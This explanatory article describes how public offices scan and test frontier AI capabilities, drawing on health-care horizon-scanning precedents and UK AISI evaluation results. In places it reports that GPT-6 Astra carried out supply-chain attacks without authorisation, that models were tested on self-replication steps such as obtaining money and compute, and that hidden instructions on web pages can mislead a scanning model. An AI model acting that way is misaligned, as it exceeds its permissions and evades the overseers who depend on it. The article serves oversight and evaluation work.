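# Horizon scanning of frontier AI capabilities by regulators

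## What a capability assessment is and why reviewers need one

Horizon scanning of frontier AI capabilities is a public oversight office's systematic search for early signs of what the most advanced AI models can do and will soon be able to do. The office uses this search to write a capability assessment, its own dated account of those abilities, which it revises at intervals or after set events. The main users are reviewers, the officials who judge a developer's submission of model access, test results and safety documents. Few jurisdictions license frontier models, so in most places a reviewer's judgement is advisory.

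Suppose a submission reports that a new model solved 74 percent of the tasks in a hacking test. The reviewer cannot tell from this score whether the test is still hard. If last year's models already solved 70 percent, the test has little room left to show improvement, so a much more capable model might gain only a few points. The reviewer also needs a comparator, meaning an existing model, tool or human performance to measure the new model against. If a model that anyone can download solves 72 percent, withholding the new one denies attackers very little, but if the best downloadable model solves only 20 percent, the submission describes a new level of capability.

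Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. The same model can score very differently with one attempt per task and no tools than with a hundred attempts and a full set of hacking software, and a developer who hopes to release the model has little reason to look for the higher score. Finally, the decision will still be in effect after the score is out of date, because people will be using the model months later, with better tools and alongside stronger competing models.

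The developer could supply some of these answers, but the reviewer would have to take its word for them. When Britain set up a public body to test advanced AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created that body, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies can't be left to assess their own work.

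### Frontier models, training compute and benchmarks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation for two American policy institutes, point out that people use "frontier" in two ways. Some mean the moving edge of what AI can do, while others mean every model above a certain level of risk, which will gradually include models far behind the edge. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the second sense, defining frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Toner and Fist think the moving edge is the more workable target for regulation because that is where the uncertainty is. An assessment probably has to cover both, since a reviewer may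 need to know what is new and also whether a year-old model, by now widely copied, is still dangerous.

Neither sense is of much use to a lawyer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed numerical threshold, and notes that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions that people give a model. But a legal duty usually has to apply before anyone has measured the capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that governments fall back on a proxy because they often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released.

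The usual proxy for capability is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as a first filter in 2023. Compute is easy to define and fairly easy to verify, and for a given type of model it tracks ability well. But the relationship changes over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP takes about 10^25 two years later (a ninth as much). At the high end, it takes less than 3 × 10^22, far below any threshold an office would consider setting. Toner and Fist add that a hard threshold encourages creative accounting, much as the American rule on reporting transactions above $10,000 led people to split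 large payments into small ones. An office can therefore use compute to decide which models to look at first, but not to establish what those models can do.

Offices begin with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different models can be given the same test. The hacking score in the submission is a benchmark result, and it measures capability, meaning what the model can do when someone tries to make it do it. How often the model does such a thing unasked is its tendency, which can change independently of capability. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, the current name of the body that Sunak created, published a simulation study of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others depend on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models had. This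 finding concerns tendency, because an equally skilled model that was less inclined to act without authorisation would have produced a lower figure.

Risk depends on capability and tendency, and also on who can access the model, what safeguards are in place and how well the likely targets can defend themselves. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which is useful when a firm writes to its own staff and harmful when a propagandist uses it, though the model's ability is the same in both cases. A capability assessment therefore gives a reviewer only one of the inputs needed to decide whether a model is too risky to release.

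### Where horizon scanning comes from

Governments practised horizon scanning long before language models became a concern. *Horizon Scanning in Government* (Habegger, 2009) traces the practice in Britain, Singapore and the Netherlands. Britain started its Foresight Programme in 1994 to identify technologies that mattered to the economy, and opened a dedicated Horizon Scanning Centre in December 2004. Singapore and the Netherlands began cross-government programmes in 2005. These programmes share the idea that large changes are preceded by weak signals, or scattered early hints of a trend, and that people who collect these hints systematically will notice the change earlier than people who rely on intuition.

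The British programme also struggled in its second phase, from 1999. It drew in more people and covered broader themes, but Habegger reports that the resulting papers yielded no coherent messages, lacked methodological rigour and had little impact. An AI office could easily repeat this, because it is much easier to collect signals than to say which of them should change a decision.

Foresight units use "mid-term" to mean roughly five to 20 years, which is of little help to somebody who must judge a model next month. Health care offers a closer precedent. Health systems scan for new medicines to prepare for their cost and clinical consequences. They do this through what specialists call an early awareness and alert system, which identifies new products, filters them, makes an early assessment of the important ones and passes the results to decision-makers. England's version began as a University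 of Birmingham team in 1998. According to *Ready for the future?*, a survey of European systems, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to adopt expects a short brief on a new product at least 20 months before launch.

Sweden's system for new medicines shows how scanning, assessment and decisions fit together. *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* (Eriksson, Wettermark and colleagues, 2017) describes a small team, mostly pharmacists, that looks for medicines one to three years from approval. The team checks regulators, journals, trial registries and other countries' systems at intervals from daily to monthly, and enters what it finds in a database. Every quarter it filters the entries against a published list of criteria, including the number of patients, the severity of the disease, the effect on costs and possible safety problems. It then writes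 an early assessment of each medicine on the shortlist. Since 2015 a national council has used those assessments to decide which medicines enter a managed introduction process. Britain's second foresight phase seems to have had no designated user of this kind for its findings.

The analogy is limited because frontier models don't pass through a public sequence comparable to a medicine's registered trials and formal application. The Swedish team can see a medicine coming for years, while an AI office has to infer much of the equivalent information. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* also finds that even health care has no standard guidance on how to report what scanners identified, selected and ranked, so an AI office has no settled reporting method to borrow.

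The rolling form does carry over. A one-off report describes a field as it stood when the report was finished. Habegger distinguishes irregular scans, which a crisis usually prompts, from periodic ones such as an annual review, and judges continuous scanning best for catching the unexpected. In a rolling assessment, the office collects evidence continuously and reissues its conclusions whenever they have changed enough to matter. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public institutions keep a permanent function for monitoring AI capabilities and review their arrangements every quarter or half-year. The reason is what the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the science, calls the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in poor rules, and governments that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed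 to harm. A rolling assessment does not remove this dilemma, but it lets an office act on what it knows now and change its mind easily later.

### The case for governments measuring AI themselves

The proposal to apply this to AI goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, which develops frontier models. They observed that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had no regular measures of AI. Officials convened experts when an issue came up, which was slow and relied on somebody noticing the issue first. Meanwhile, the field was publishing benchmark results, papers and data that governments could have collected.

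Whittlestone and Clark distinguish between measuring AI systems and monitoring them. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, such as how well a system performs a task. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to track changes over time. In their example of face recognition, the Gender Shades project found in 2018 that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and a year later the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems. Both were audits at a point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous measurement. Repeated measurement also makes it possible to compare rates of progress, which a single test can't show. If tools for attacking computer systems were improving faster than tools for defending them, a government tracking both could see this and fund defence.

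They thought governments should own this work, even where contractors did parts of it, because officials would then set the questions and build their own skills. They thought the most likely failure was a measuring body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". Without such a scheme, they predicted, the gap in knowledge between companies and governments would widen, releases would take policymakers by surprise, and hurried lawmaking would follow. At least the prediction of surprise came true. After ChatGPT appeared, the minister admitted in the foreword to the British founding paper that "we were surprised by rapid and unexpected progress".

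In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test AI systems that any customer could buy, and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. Government offices now see some models before release, and the field's second founding text helps explain why this came to seem necessary.

Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued in 2023 that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error on its training task tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data. But researchers had seen performance on particular tasks, such as modular arithmetic and unscrambling words, stay near zero over a range of model sizes and then rise steeply. A developer may train a model that has a dangerous skill without planning to, and may miss the skill in testing because nobody can test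 for everything.

The paper acknowledges a dispute over whether such jumps are real. Sceptics argue that the scoring method can produce them. For example, a task of ten steps might count as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves the whole task about 11 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time solves it about 60 percent of the time. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore appear as a jump in the score. This matters for forecasting because an office that measured the individual steps might have seen the jump coming, while a reviewer who did not measure them could still be surprised. An attacker also needs the whole task to work, so a model can suddenly become much more useful to an attacker even if its skill improved steadily.

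The paper's other observations concern how long a test result stays valid. Users and developers keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, such as further training on specialised data, prompts that make it reason step by step, and access to a search engine or other software. A result from release day can therefore understate what the same model can do a year later. Abilities also spread beyond the original developer. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, the numbers that make up a trained model, were on public websites within a week of their restricted release to researchers. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. The paper's examples are not all equally strong (a footnote acknowledges that the cheap imitation of ChatGPT fell short of the original), but they are enough to show that a comparator needs a date.

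### Who can compel, and who can only ask

Anderljung and colleagues also considered licensing, under which a developer needs government permission before releasing a frontier model, or perhaps before training one. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned against rushing into it. For frontier models, it remains mostly a proposal. Notification is a lighter requirement, under which the developer must tell the authorities about a model but need not wait for their consent. This is law in the European Union. According to the European Commission, companies must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Under voluntary pre-release review, which Britain and the United States use, the developer agrees to let an office test the model early.

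Three offices are central to this work. The UK AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, tests leading models before and after release but cannot compel a developer to submit a model or block its release. According to its founding paper, it is not a regulator, takes no release decisions and does not declare systems safe. This may change, since the UK's AI minister defends voluntary testing but has not ruled out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported the most recent of these agreements in May. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission,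 has been able to demand information and model access, impose fines and, as its strongest measure, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

An office without powers arguably needs a good assessment more than an office with them, because it can rely only on its credibility. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. The Star reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that security experts widely cited its findings, which appeared six days after the announcement. A reviewer has little time in six days to work out from scratch what earlier models could do.

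An office has to build that baseline beforehand. It gathers evidence from public sources, its own tests, outside experts and developers, then uses that evidence to write the assessment. It revises the assessment on a fixed date, or sooner if a revision trigger (an event or measurement named in advance) occurs. The reviewer with the 74 percent score then uses the current version to make her decision.

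## Watching public sources for early signs of new capabilities

An office can read papers, download open models and study building permits without asking any developer, so public sources are the easiest place to begin a capability assessment. They are also noisy, so the office needs a procedure for sorting them. Health agencies have the most developed one. EuroScan, an international network of agencies that scan for new treatments and devices, published its methods toolkit in 2009, and Simpson (2014) edited a later edition, *Toolkit for the identification and assessment of new and emerging health technologies*. *Models of integrated care for older people with frailty*, a study that followed the toolkit, lists the toolkit's steps as detecting signals, filtering them, ranking them, assessing the important ones, sending out the results and keeping them up to date. Before detecting signals, the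 office has to decide what to look for and where.

### From scope to briefing

A scan starts from a decision that somebody will have to make. The office turns that decision into a written scope, which states what kinds of technology count and how far ahead to look. *Horizon scanning at EMA* (Dias Correia, Cordo’ and colleagues, 2026) gives the horizon of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) as three to ten years. The NIHR Innovation Observatory, the British national scanning centre at Newcastle University, looks for medicines three to five years from approval or launch, according to *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023).

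For medical devices, the Observatory uses technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that runs from basic research to a proven product. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Mkwashi and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies*, call levels 8 and 9 imminent, 4 to 7 transitional and 1 to 3 emerging. They have not yet formally validated this framework.

A scan misses whatever falls outside its scope, and offices sometimes limit the scope to areas where they have enough data. The EU's 2025 report on emerging health technologies listed 15 devices but left out in-vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) because of limited data, according to the consultancy MTR Consult. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether any important diagnostics were coming.

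Once the scope is settled, the office lists its sources. The Observatory relies mainly on clinical trial registries, news and press releases, and meetings at which companies describe their pipelines. It then checks each medicine against UK PharmaScan, a database that the companies fill in. In the EU, the health technology assessment regulation makes scanning a legal task. EUPATI's *Horizon Scanning work according to the HTAR* lists study registries, scientific reports, the EMA and developers among the sources. A source list can go out of date unnoticed. *OP45 Adapting To Change* (Khan, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Observatory has since added trials in Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore because British regulatory procedures changed.

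At the collection stage, staff turn documents into dated records. EMA staff screen literature, funding calls and official reports every day with a tool the agency built. The Observatory keeps a record for each medicine and intended use, with its trials and expected dates. The European Commission describes a looser arrangement among EU institutions, whose staff post "signs of new" on a shared platform and meet monthly to look for connections. Staff often lose track of a claim's source at this stage. One press release can lead to forty news stories, which make a single claim look like a trend unless the record traces them back to that release.

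The office then discards most of what it has collected, using criteria it set beforehand. EMA assesses trends that other organisations have reported by unmet medical need, likely regulatory impact, fit with its own priorities and novelty, which includes any risk to public health. *Looking at the fringes of MedTech innovation* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Beyer and colleagues, 2023), a review of scanning methods for devices, started with 8,888 records and kept 49 papers, or about one in 180. That was a literature search and not a live scan, but at a similar ratio nobody will reread the rejected items, so an important one that looked dull will be lost.

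EMA ranks the remaining signals once a year with the help of expert meetings or surveys. *Health horizons* describes a two-round World Health Organization exercise in which EMA experts took part. Experts proposed signals, scored them for impact, plausibility and novelty, then discussed the highest scorers and scored those again. When scores are averaged, an expert who has seen something the others haven't will usually be outvoted. Ranking once a year also means that a signal can go unranked for almost twelve months, which may be tolerable for gene therapy but is far too slow for AI.

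The few highest-ranked topics get a full examination. EMA's report on Alzheimer's disease found that results in animals had not carried over to people, and that no biomarker had qualified as a substitute for clinical outcomes. These findings led to a concept paper proposing to update the agency's guideline on Alzheimer's trials. Reports under the EU regulation must estimate a technology's clinical impact and its organisational and financial consequences. Readers of a long report may remember its estimates without their uncertainty ranges.

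Finally, the results have to reach someone in time to be used. The Observatory used to brief NICE, the body that decides which new medicines to recommend to the English health service, 17 to 20 months before expected approval. Since November 2021 it has been able to do so up to 24 months ahead. NICE sent back 27 of the 693 topics it received between April 2017 and October 2021, most often because they had arrived too early. If a company dropped its plans after the briefing, the Observatory did not routinely find out, so reviewers could be preparing for a medicine that was no longer coming.

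### How accurate health scans have been

NICE prioritised 94 percent of those 693 topics, but that figure covers only what the Observatory sent, so it does not count medicines the Observatory missed. About 20 percent of the topics later stalled, mostly because companies withdrew applications or chose not to submit evidence. Spain's scan for technologies other than medicines identified 338 between 2016 and 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) found, in a preliminary analysis of the scan's main sources, that 31 percent had gone on to a full assessment and that the scan had spotted all of these three years earlier. That is useful notice, but the result has a similar gap, because it does not show how many assessed technologies the scan missed.

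An older study, *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004), did count misses. It assessed the predictions of the centre that preceded the Observatory as one would a medical test, comparing them with experts' views of each technology's impact three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71 percent of the technologies that turned out to matter (its sensitivity) and passed over 73 percent of those that did not (its specificity). Its flags were correct only 14 percent of the time, and its dismissals 98 percent of the time.

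These figures are consistent only if roughly 6 in every 100 candidate technologies are important. Out of 100 candidates, the centre would catch 4 of the 6 that matter and miss 2. It would also flag about 25 of the 94 that don't matter, so the health service would receive about 29 warnings, of which 4 would be real. The 98 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a centre that dismissed every candidate would be right 94 percent of the time.

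The sensitivity figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to 92 percent, about the interval that five hits out of seven would give. Simpson and colleagues add that a warning can lower its own measured accuracy, because a health service that prepares for a technology may reduce its impact.

Predicting dates is harder still, even for the companies that make the products. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compares company forecasts with the actual dates for drugs that won European approval between 2009 and 2013. Companies predicted 44 percent of application dates and 24 percent of approval dates to within a month. Of 108 forecasts of approval dates, 59 were too early. The scanning centre held a forecast for only 123 of the 194 drugs approved, although it may have known about some of the others.

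Forecasts for the EU's new system also seem to be too optimistic. Under the regulation, member states jointly assess how well certain new treatments work compared with existing ones. EMA expected 25 of these assessments in 2025, according to the pharmaceutical services company Cencora (2025), but *HTA Regulation* (Spony, 2026) counted only 13 under way on 3 February 2026. *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (Barbuto, 2026) reported that 18 had begun between the system's start and late June, so at most five had started since Spony's count. Barbuto had earlier presented the official estimate for 2026, which was about 50 assessments for medicines and five for devices. The emerging-technology report had informed that year's work programme, according to a notice carried by the surgeons' confederation CEORL-HNS. Barbuto still expected a steep rise during 2026, and many of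 the missing products may just be late.

### What replaces the trial register

All of these scans drew on a development pipeline that outsiders can see. *The Evolving Horizon of Oncology* started with 1,426 mid-stage and late-stage cancer trials in a commercial database and identified 707 that tested a product for its first use. Development times suggested that 522 of these could reach EMA between 2026 and 2029. Applying known success rates reduced the estimate to a few dozen products, 54 of them in the main oncology group. This method works because a trial record gives the product, disease, phase and expected finish date, and many earlier trials show how often products fail at each phase.

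The method used to forecast new drugs relies on information that is not available for AI. Developers do not have to announce training runs to the public, and there is no historical record of how often models at a given stage of development go on to acquire a capability such as hacking. Even within health care, a 2023 review by Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues concluded that the drug method cannot be applied to devices, because they develop differently and face different rules. Their 2026 framework puts the typical life of a device at 18 to 24 months, and a frontier model can be out of date sooner than that.

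The nearest substitute is a register that the office writes itself, with an entry for each leading developer and its next expected model. Staff can record the developer's computing capacity, the date and results of its last release, its usual interval between releases, and the gap between its best model and the best downloadable one. Xavier proposes tracking five abilities: how long a model can work unaided, tool use, work with images and other media, reasoning at the time of use, and reliability in particular fields. Every entry will contain guesses, and staff should mark them as such.

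Facts that nobody announces can still leave public traces. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) retells the story and proposes a similar way to track how governments use AI. The main public sources on model capabilities differ a good deal in what they can show and when. The timings below are rough.

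| Public source | What it can reveal | When the signal arrives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | New methods, with results that others can try to repeat | Weeks to months after the work | Methods that companies keep secret |
| Model documentation | The developer's own test results and stated limits | Usually on release, often months after training | Tests that the developer did not run or publish |
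| Downloadable weights | What anyone can do with the model, including after further training | On release, though usually behind the best closed models | The abilities of closed models |
| Code repositories | Tools that get more out of existing models | Often within days | Whether a tool works as its makers claim |
| Chip and data-centre data | Roughly how large a training run could be | Months or years ahead | What the developer will do with the machines |
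| Job advertisements | Fields that a company is moving into | Months ahead | Whether the project exists yet or will succeed |
| Incident databases | What models have done outside tests | After the event, once someone reports it | Near misses and how common the problem is |

In this table, signals about a model's inputs appear earlier than signals about its abilities. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but published its documentation in March 2023, so for seven months there was no direct public evidence of what the model could do. A large new data centre might have warned outsiders earlier that a major new model was coming, but it would not have shown them whether the model would be good at biology.

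Code repositories deserve more attention than they usually get, because a new tool can make an existing model more capable than earlier tests showed, without a new release to prompt retesting. Downloadable weights are the only one of these sources that lets an office check a claim itself, so they are the natural point to move from scanning to testing.

Unlike data-centre permits, incident records describe real behaviour, but only after it has happened. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Offices therefore rely on press reports. Xavier cites OECD work that found media attention to AI incidents varies widely by theme and over time. A doubling of news stories about AI fraud could reflect twice as much fraud or just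 more interest from editors.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, publishes its scans in its Tech Horizons reports. The first, published in December 2022, looked two to five years ahead and covered consumer health technology, connected devices, immersive technology and decentralised finance. Language models were not among its four subjects, although ChatGPT had come out a few weeks before. This may be partly because a scan that starts two years out has no natural place for a technology that has just arrived. An AI office needs to start its scan from the present. The 2024 edition of Tech Horizons included personalised AI and next-generation search.

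### Ranking three signals

Suppose an office has three signals left after filtering and time to examine only one. The first is a free tool that lets a year-old downloadable model carry out hacking tasks on its own. The second is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, reporting that a model helped beginners plan dangerous work with viruses. The third is a set of building permits for a data centre that could support a training run ten times larger than any so far. Staff score each signal from 1 to 5 (most pressing) on impact, likelihood, nearness in time and confidence in the evidence.

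| Signal | Impact | Likelihood | Nearness | Confidence | Equal weights | Impact weighted 70% | Impact × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tool | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | **4.25** | 3.5 | 15 |
| Virus preprint | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | **4.2** | 10 |
| Data centre | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | **16** |

With equal weights, the hacking tool ranks first and the preprint last. If impact gets 70 percent of the weight and the other criteria 10 percent each, the order reverses. The preprint overtakes the tool when impact gets about 54 percent of the weight. If the office instead multiplies impact by likelihood, the data centre comes first by one point. The scores are the same in every case, so the choice of formula determines which signal ranks first. An office should therefore fix its weights before anyone scores a signal, and check whether the top signal still ranks first after a reasonable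 change in them.

Confidence probably doesn't belong in the sum. Thin evidence for the virus finding is a reason to investigate it more closely, but the equal-weight formula lowers its priority. Removing confidence and weighting the other three criteria equally moves the preprint from last place to a tie with the data centre. The office could then use confidence to choose the follow-up. A serious claim with weak evidence needs a quick attempt to repeat the result, while a well-supported one can go straight to a reviewer.

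### Scanning with language models

Much of this reading is routine enough to automate. The Observatory already gathers and sifts its material partly by machine, and the scan in *Health horizons* used text mining alongside its experts. Language models can go further by applying a written criterion to documents that share no keywords with it, but the office needs to know how often they flag irrelevant documents and how often they miss relevant ones.

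Atkinson and O'Bryan ran a commercial classifier, which estimates how much of a text is AI-written, on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. They used the documents from 2021 to measure false alarms, since these predate the mass use of language models and almost anything flagged in them would be an error. The scores for that year were close to zero. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing, and the average flagged share was 7 percent for the Chinese sources and 5 percent for the American ones.

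The study concerns governments' use of AI, not what models can do, but an office could copy the design by running its own classifier on material from before a capability existed. The control does not measure how much AI text the classifier missed, and paraphrasing can keep AI text from being detected. Atkinson and O'Bryan would use a change in the scores only to choose which sources people should examine more closely.

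It is harder to measure how many relevant items a language model wrongly rejects. Suppose a model reads 10,000 items a month and rejects 9,500, and an official rereads 200 of the rejects, picked at random, and finds no mistakes. That result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 percent, or about 140 wrongly rejected items. If only 50 or so items a month matter, the model could have rejected most of them.

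Planting known items in the stream is a better way to measure how many important signals the model misses. If the office mixes in 60 signals that experts have already judged important and the model passes 57, its miss rate is about 5 percent, with a plausible range of 2 to 14 percent. The planted items have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model may recognise a signal from having read about what happened next. They should also include some that look unimportant at first, because the obvious ones would get through any filter. Developers can also write pages to mislead the model, for instance by hiding instructions that lead it to rate a page as routine. The planted set should therefore include a few doctored pages, and a person should read the original document behind every signal that reaches the ranking.

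## Testing successive models to measure change

A test score shows how one model did on one set of tasks. To measure change, an office has to give each new model the same tasks under the same conditions, then work out how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. This is hard because scores also change when testers improve their tools, raise their spending limits or replace tasks.

### From repeated tests to a trend

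Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines results from more than 30 of them. The tasks range from answering science questions to breaking into simulated computer networks. Many of the charts show the best result that any model had reached by each date, so a weak new release doesn't pull the line down.

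The task set has to stay fixed. If an office adds ten hard tasks in June, a model tested in July will score lower than an equally good one tested in May. The office also has to keep the tasks private, or the next model may learn the answers from the internet during training.

Each model normally attempted each task ten times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next try. AISI calculated each task's success rate and averaged the rates across tasks. It then calculated a standard error, which indicates how much the average might have differed with another sample of similar tasks. The standard error is the standard deviation of the task rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, it is 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points, so an average of 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 58 percent. Adding 300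 similar tasks would halve the width of this interval, whereas running each task a hundred times would barely narrow it.

Human baselines make the scores easier to interpret. Specialists, mostly with doctorates, scored 38 percent on AISI's biology questions, so a model that scores 50 percent has outperformed them, even though 50 percent would look like a poor exam result.

Elicitation is harder to hold constant. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also reached a 25 percent success rate using about 13 percent of the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) it had needed before. An office that upgraded its scaffold between testing two models could easily mistake a gain like this for progress in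 the models.

Freezing the scaffold avoids that mistake, but a scaffold built for last year's models may limit how well this year's perform. An office that has the budget should probably run both a frozen setup, to measure the trend, and its best current setup, to estimate what a determined attacker could do.

### What the first Trends Report found

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of the hacking tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level. Two years later they completed half of them, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could finish a task that normally requires ten years' experience. AISI also found that in early 2023 models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a human expert under ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take an expert more than an hour. AISI estimated that this task length doubled roughly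 every eight months, and called that doubling time an upper bound.

In biology, models passed the expert baseline of 38 percent on open-ended questions in 2024. The best later score was about 61 percent, which is 60 percent higher than the baseline in relative terms. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90 percent above the experts.

In a separate study, people without a scientific background were asked to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply 54 percent for the AI group. AISI also reports that novices who interacted more with a model during laboratory work were more likely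 to succeed, but this is weaker evidence, because the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

AISI tested autonomy with software tasks that take a person at least an hour. The success rate rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent by mid-2025. AISI also tested models on simplified versions of the steps they would need to copy themselves across the internet, and the best score rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent. Models were better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at keeping a copy running.

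The report does not name the models behind its results, so a reviewer can't use it to look up a specific model's results for comparison. AISI also says its results may underestimate what models can do, because it often could not train them further and did not give them as much computing time as they could use.

### Hacking tests in 2026

A shorter estimate soon replaced the eight-month figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a February estimate of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, based on the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human timings are less reliable, because experts attempted just over a third of the tasks and AISI estimated how long an expert would take on the rest.

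AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. The cap lowers every score and probably the measured growth rate too, because the newest models gain the most from larger token budgets. A later post in AISI's index confirms that raising such caps changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve.

By May the test suite had become a limitation because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, despite the cap. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

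Cyber ranges, the simulated networks, are harder to exhaust because a model has to complete a long attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* then reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and that no model had completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Within weeks, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Because both versions had the same name, an office has to record exactly which version it tested.

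AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The goal was to recover a scrambled password belonging to the research network's administrator. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

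The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, something AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

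Several test conditions limit what the result means:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so members of the public would not get the same behaviour from the released versions.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates.
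- The network was small and ran entirely on its own premises, while most organisations depend on cloud services.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details.

The setup error weakens the absolute claim most, because the models never had to break in from outside. It weakens the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less, provided that model had the same head start. Twelve successes in only 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent. All of the runs attacked the same network, so they provide very little evidence of how often the model would succeed against a different one.

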